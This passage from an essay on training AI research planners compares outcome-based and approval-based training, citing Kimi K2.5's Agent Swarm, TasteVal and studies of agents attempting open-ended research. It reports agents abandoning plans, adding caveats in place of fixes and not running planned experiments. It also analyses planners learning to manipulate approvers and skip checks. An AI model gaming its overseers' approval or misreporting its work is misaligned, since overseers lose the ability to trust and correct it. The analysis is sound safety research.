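Some companies already train orchestrators on outcomes. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), recent models, including the company's earlier Kimi K2-Thinking, are getting better at breaking a problem into a multi-step plan and carrying it out over many actions. K2.5 adds Agent Swarm, which lets the model split a task among subagents working in parallel.

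Prompting Guide, a website about building with language models, describes three parts of the orchestrator's reward. The first rewards it for running subagents in parallel, because otherwise it tends to do everything in sequence. The second rewards it when subagents finish their subtasks, which stops it from launching many subagents with nothing useful to do. The third depends on the quality of the overall answer, so the orchestrator is trained on outcomes, though on tasks much shorter than a research project.

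The training also measures a run's length in critical steps, meaning steps on the critical path. For example, if an orchestrator takes 5 steps to divide a task, launches three parallel subagents that take 10, 20 and 30 steps, and then takes 5 steps to combine their answers, the total is 70 steps, but only 40 of them are critical.

According to Kimi, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the swarm to reach the same performance on wide searches, and the swarm cut running time by 80% in the company's own tests. Wide searches suit this approach unusually well because agents looking up different facts rarely have to wait for each other.

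The same reward would fit the duplicates project badly. An agent's step might take a few seconds, while a training run takes six hours, so the penalty would have to count hours instead of steps. Even then, the orchestrator couldn't remove the dependencies between rounds. It would also have a reason to skip checks, because testing the filter before a run lengthens the critical path and is penalized, while running a redundant experiment alongside the others is not. The reward for a good final answer would have to outweigh that incentive.

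Outcome training can clearly teach a model to divide work. But training on a reviewer's approval might teach this too, since the reviewer can usually see, without waiting for the result, whether two searches depend on each other.

### What AI planners can do now

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest test of an AI planner in decomposed research. One model described experiments and interpreted the results, but never wrote or ran experiment code. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, did the coding. Each attempt at one of eight research tasks could use 40 hours of one H100 chip and 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts plan experiments with the same coder and budgets, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

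One study measured a planner's efficiency by how much computing it needed to match a given result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $282, including the coder and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. So the models have improved mostly by reaching good results with less computing.

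Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so the efficiency figure also measures how much a planner shortens a chain of dependent experiments. If Opus 5.5 were 2.3 times as efficient on the duplicates project, it could finish in five rounds instead of ten. That would take 35 hours plus a few hours of human time, compared with 80 hours for a person with the same tools.

The duplicates project isn't much like these tasks, though, because each task came with a score that the planner could check as it went. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule, so the planner had to work out for itself how to measure progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The human experts always had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them.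 Taken at face value, 0.54 would mean 19 rounds and 133 hours before counting any human time, which is far slower than letting a person choose.

Splitting planning from coding didn't make the research worse. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it only planned and 0.80 when it did everything itself, although the split version cost about twice as much. Another AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and judged that none contained a new idea. The experts had no new ideas either. About 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. Forty GPU-hours may be too little to invent anything.

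Planners did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The agents did all of the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. They clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

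Most of the failures were in planning. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours based on small tests, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the thing it was looking for didn't exist. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the work wasn't good enough, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Each run spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

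A simple loop can get an agent to spend its whole budget. In a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were still too small and it still made no new contribution. The study covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers.

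In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, three slightly older agents wrote 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science, and none of the papers met the standard of a top conference. About half relied on experiments that were too small, and in about a quarter the agent didn't carry out the experiments it had planned. The agent running Kimi K2.5 planned the most experiments per paper, about 13, and failed to carry out its plan most often, in a third of papers. These results are only weak evidence about Agent Swarm, since the study gave each agent a simple setup, but training a model to divide up searches evidently doesn't make it a good research planner.

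When the researchers reran the GPU-based topics with OpenAI's Codex agent on faster chips, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. If the problem was the agents' choice of experiments, faster chips would only have let them run poor experiments more quickly.

Companies seem to have reached a similar view of what to trust agents with. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

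### Whether judgment has to come from outcomes

The best argument for long-horizon training is that research judgment comes from seeing how projects turn out. Researchers learn which hunches to trust by following good and bad ones for years. If they can't fully explain what they learned, they can't write it as a rule for an approver, and a planner that never sees outcomes may never acquire it. The benefits of many choices also appear late, so a reward given in round 1 can't include a benefit that appears in round 9.

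Approvers can often predict late payoffs, so these are less of a problem than they seem. The strongest human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. Measuring it gains nothing in the first round but prevents mistakes for the rest of the project. An experienced researcher knows this and can reward it straight away. This fails only for payoffs that no approver can predict.

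An approver also doesn't need to plan as well as the system being trained. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging a plan is easier than making one, so a planner could learn to make better plans than its approver would have. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since they found faults that the agents couldn't fix. But both papers the reviewers assessed were bad, so the experiments can't show whether they could recognise a good one.

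A planner can also learn some judgment from outcomes without long-horizon training. A developer could train it to predict the results of finished experiments and reward each prediction separately. The planner can't influence a result that already exists, so it has nothing to gain by scheming. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks. Current models are about halfway between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by around October 2030.

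Knowing which experiments are worth running is a different skill from predicting their results. The agents tested in *rTaste* each proposed five cheap experiments based on a recent paper, predicted whether each would reach a threshold fixed in advance, and ranked them. They were worse at judging their own proposals, which is a reason to have someone other than the planner approve its plans.

Long-horizon training on research also becomes expensive when the projects are large. Forty hours on one H100 costs about $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used, so 10,000 practice projects would cost about $1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If each project needed 1,000 chips for the same 40 hours, they would cost about $1 billion. A company would probably train its planner on small projects and hope that the judgment carried over to large ones, although methods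 that work on small models often fail on large ones. Approvers can judge a plan for a large project without anyone running the project.

The remaining reply is that a person can make the few decisions that planners are worst at. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments often corrected small mistakes, but they never abandoned a whole approach and started again. One agent had rejected all six of its approaches after fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. A researcher could have read its log in an hour and told it to repeat the most promising test with more data. The table of orchestrators includes two one-hour reviews for this purpose, which add 2 hours to a 75-hour project.

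Long-horizon training may still have an advantage despite these replies. The advantage is probably strongest when experiments are short and use little compute, the final score is hard to fake, and experts are bad at guessing what will work. Speeding up the training of a small model nearly meets these conditions. The advantage is probably weakest when each experiment takes days and the goal is hard to score, because training then produces little feedback, and that feedback is easy to game.

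A direct test would train one copy of a model on approval and another on outcomes, then count how many rounds each needs on new projects. In the duplicates project, if the outcome-trained planner saved one round in ten, it would be about 15% faster, including the human time saved. A company might give up that speed to avoid a planner with hidden aims, but it would be much less willing to give up a twofold speedup.

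We can't tell from the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether a planner needs long-horizon training, because outsiders don't know how companies trained them. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that planning skill has so far improved as a by-product of general progress, and that companies may not yet train for it directly. If so, planners have improved quickly without special training on the outcomes of research projects, but they could improve much faster once companies start that training.

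### How far approval can be trusted

Step-level training depends on the approver's judgment, which a planner can gain by influencing. Farquhar and colleagues show that their method removes the incentive to set up a later reward but not the incentive to manipulate the current approval. A planner could learn to write proposals that sound careful, cite the right papers and promise a clean result, whether or not the experiments are any good.

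People may be easy to influence in this way, as they were in the trial of secretly biased agents that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The participants were making choices with an agent's help, and a researcher approving an experiment in their own field might be harder to influence. But an approver who rejects only obviously bad plans would still let most poor plans through.

Another weakness is that approvers may stop admitting when they can't tell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people answered six hard questions about films. Those without AI declined to answer about 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI tool almost always answered. In a follow-up with 812 people, paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones didn't significantly change this. Film trivia is very different from research, but an approver reading an AI planner's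 confident proposal is in a similar position, and often nobody knows whether an experiment will work.

Wrong approvals do more damage during training than afterwards. A person who wrongly approves a plan in a running project sets the team back a round or two. But if thousands of verdicts are used as training rewards and the approvers tend to favour confident proposals, the planner learns to write confident proposals for every later project.

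A developer can reduce this risk by not letting the planner justify its plans to the approver. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent is more likely to learn to game the approval if it is asked to explain its choice before the approver scores it. An approver who sees only the proposed experiments, the earlier results and the budget is harder to sway, but may also reject good plans because they don't understand them.

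Checking the evidence behind a proposal also helps. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, an AI reviewer that read only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers with access to the code and logs as well scored them 0.85 points lower. An approver who relies on the planner's summary of the last round wouldn't see the underlying evidence either, so the 12 minutes allowed for reading each plan would have to include time to check the raw results.
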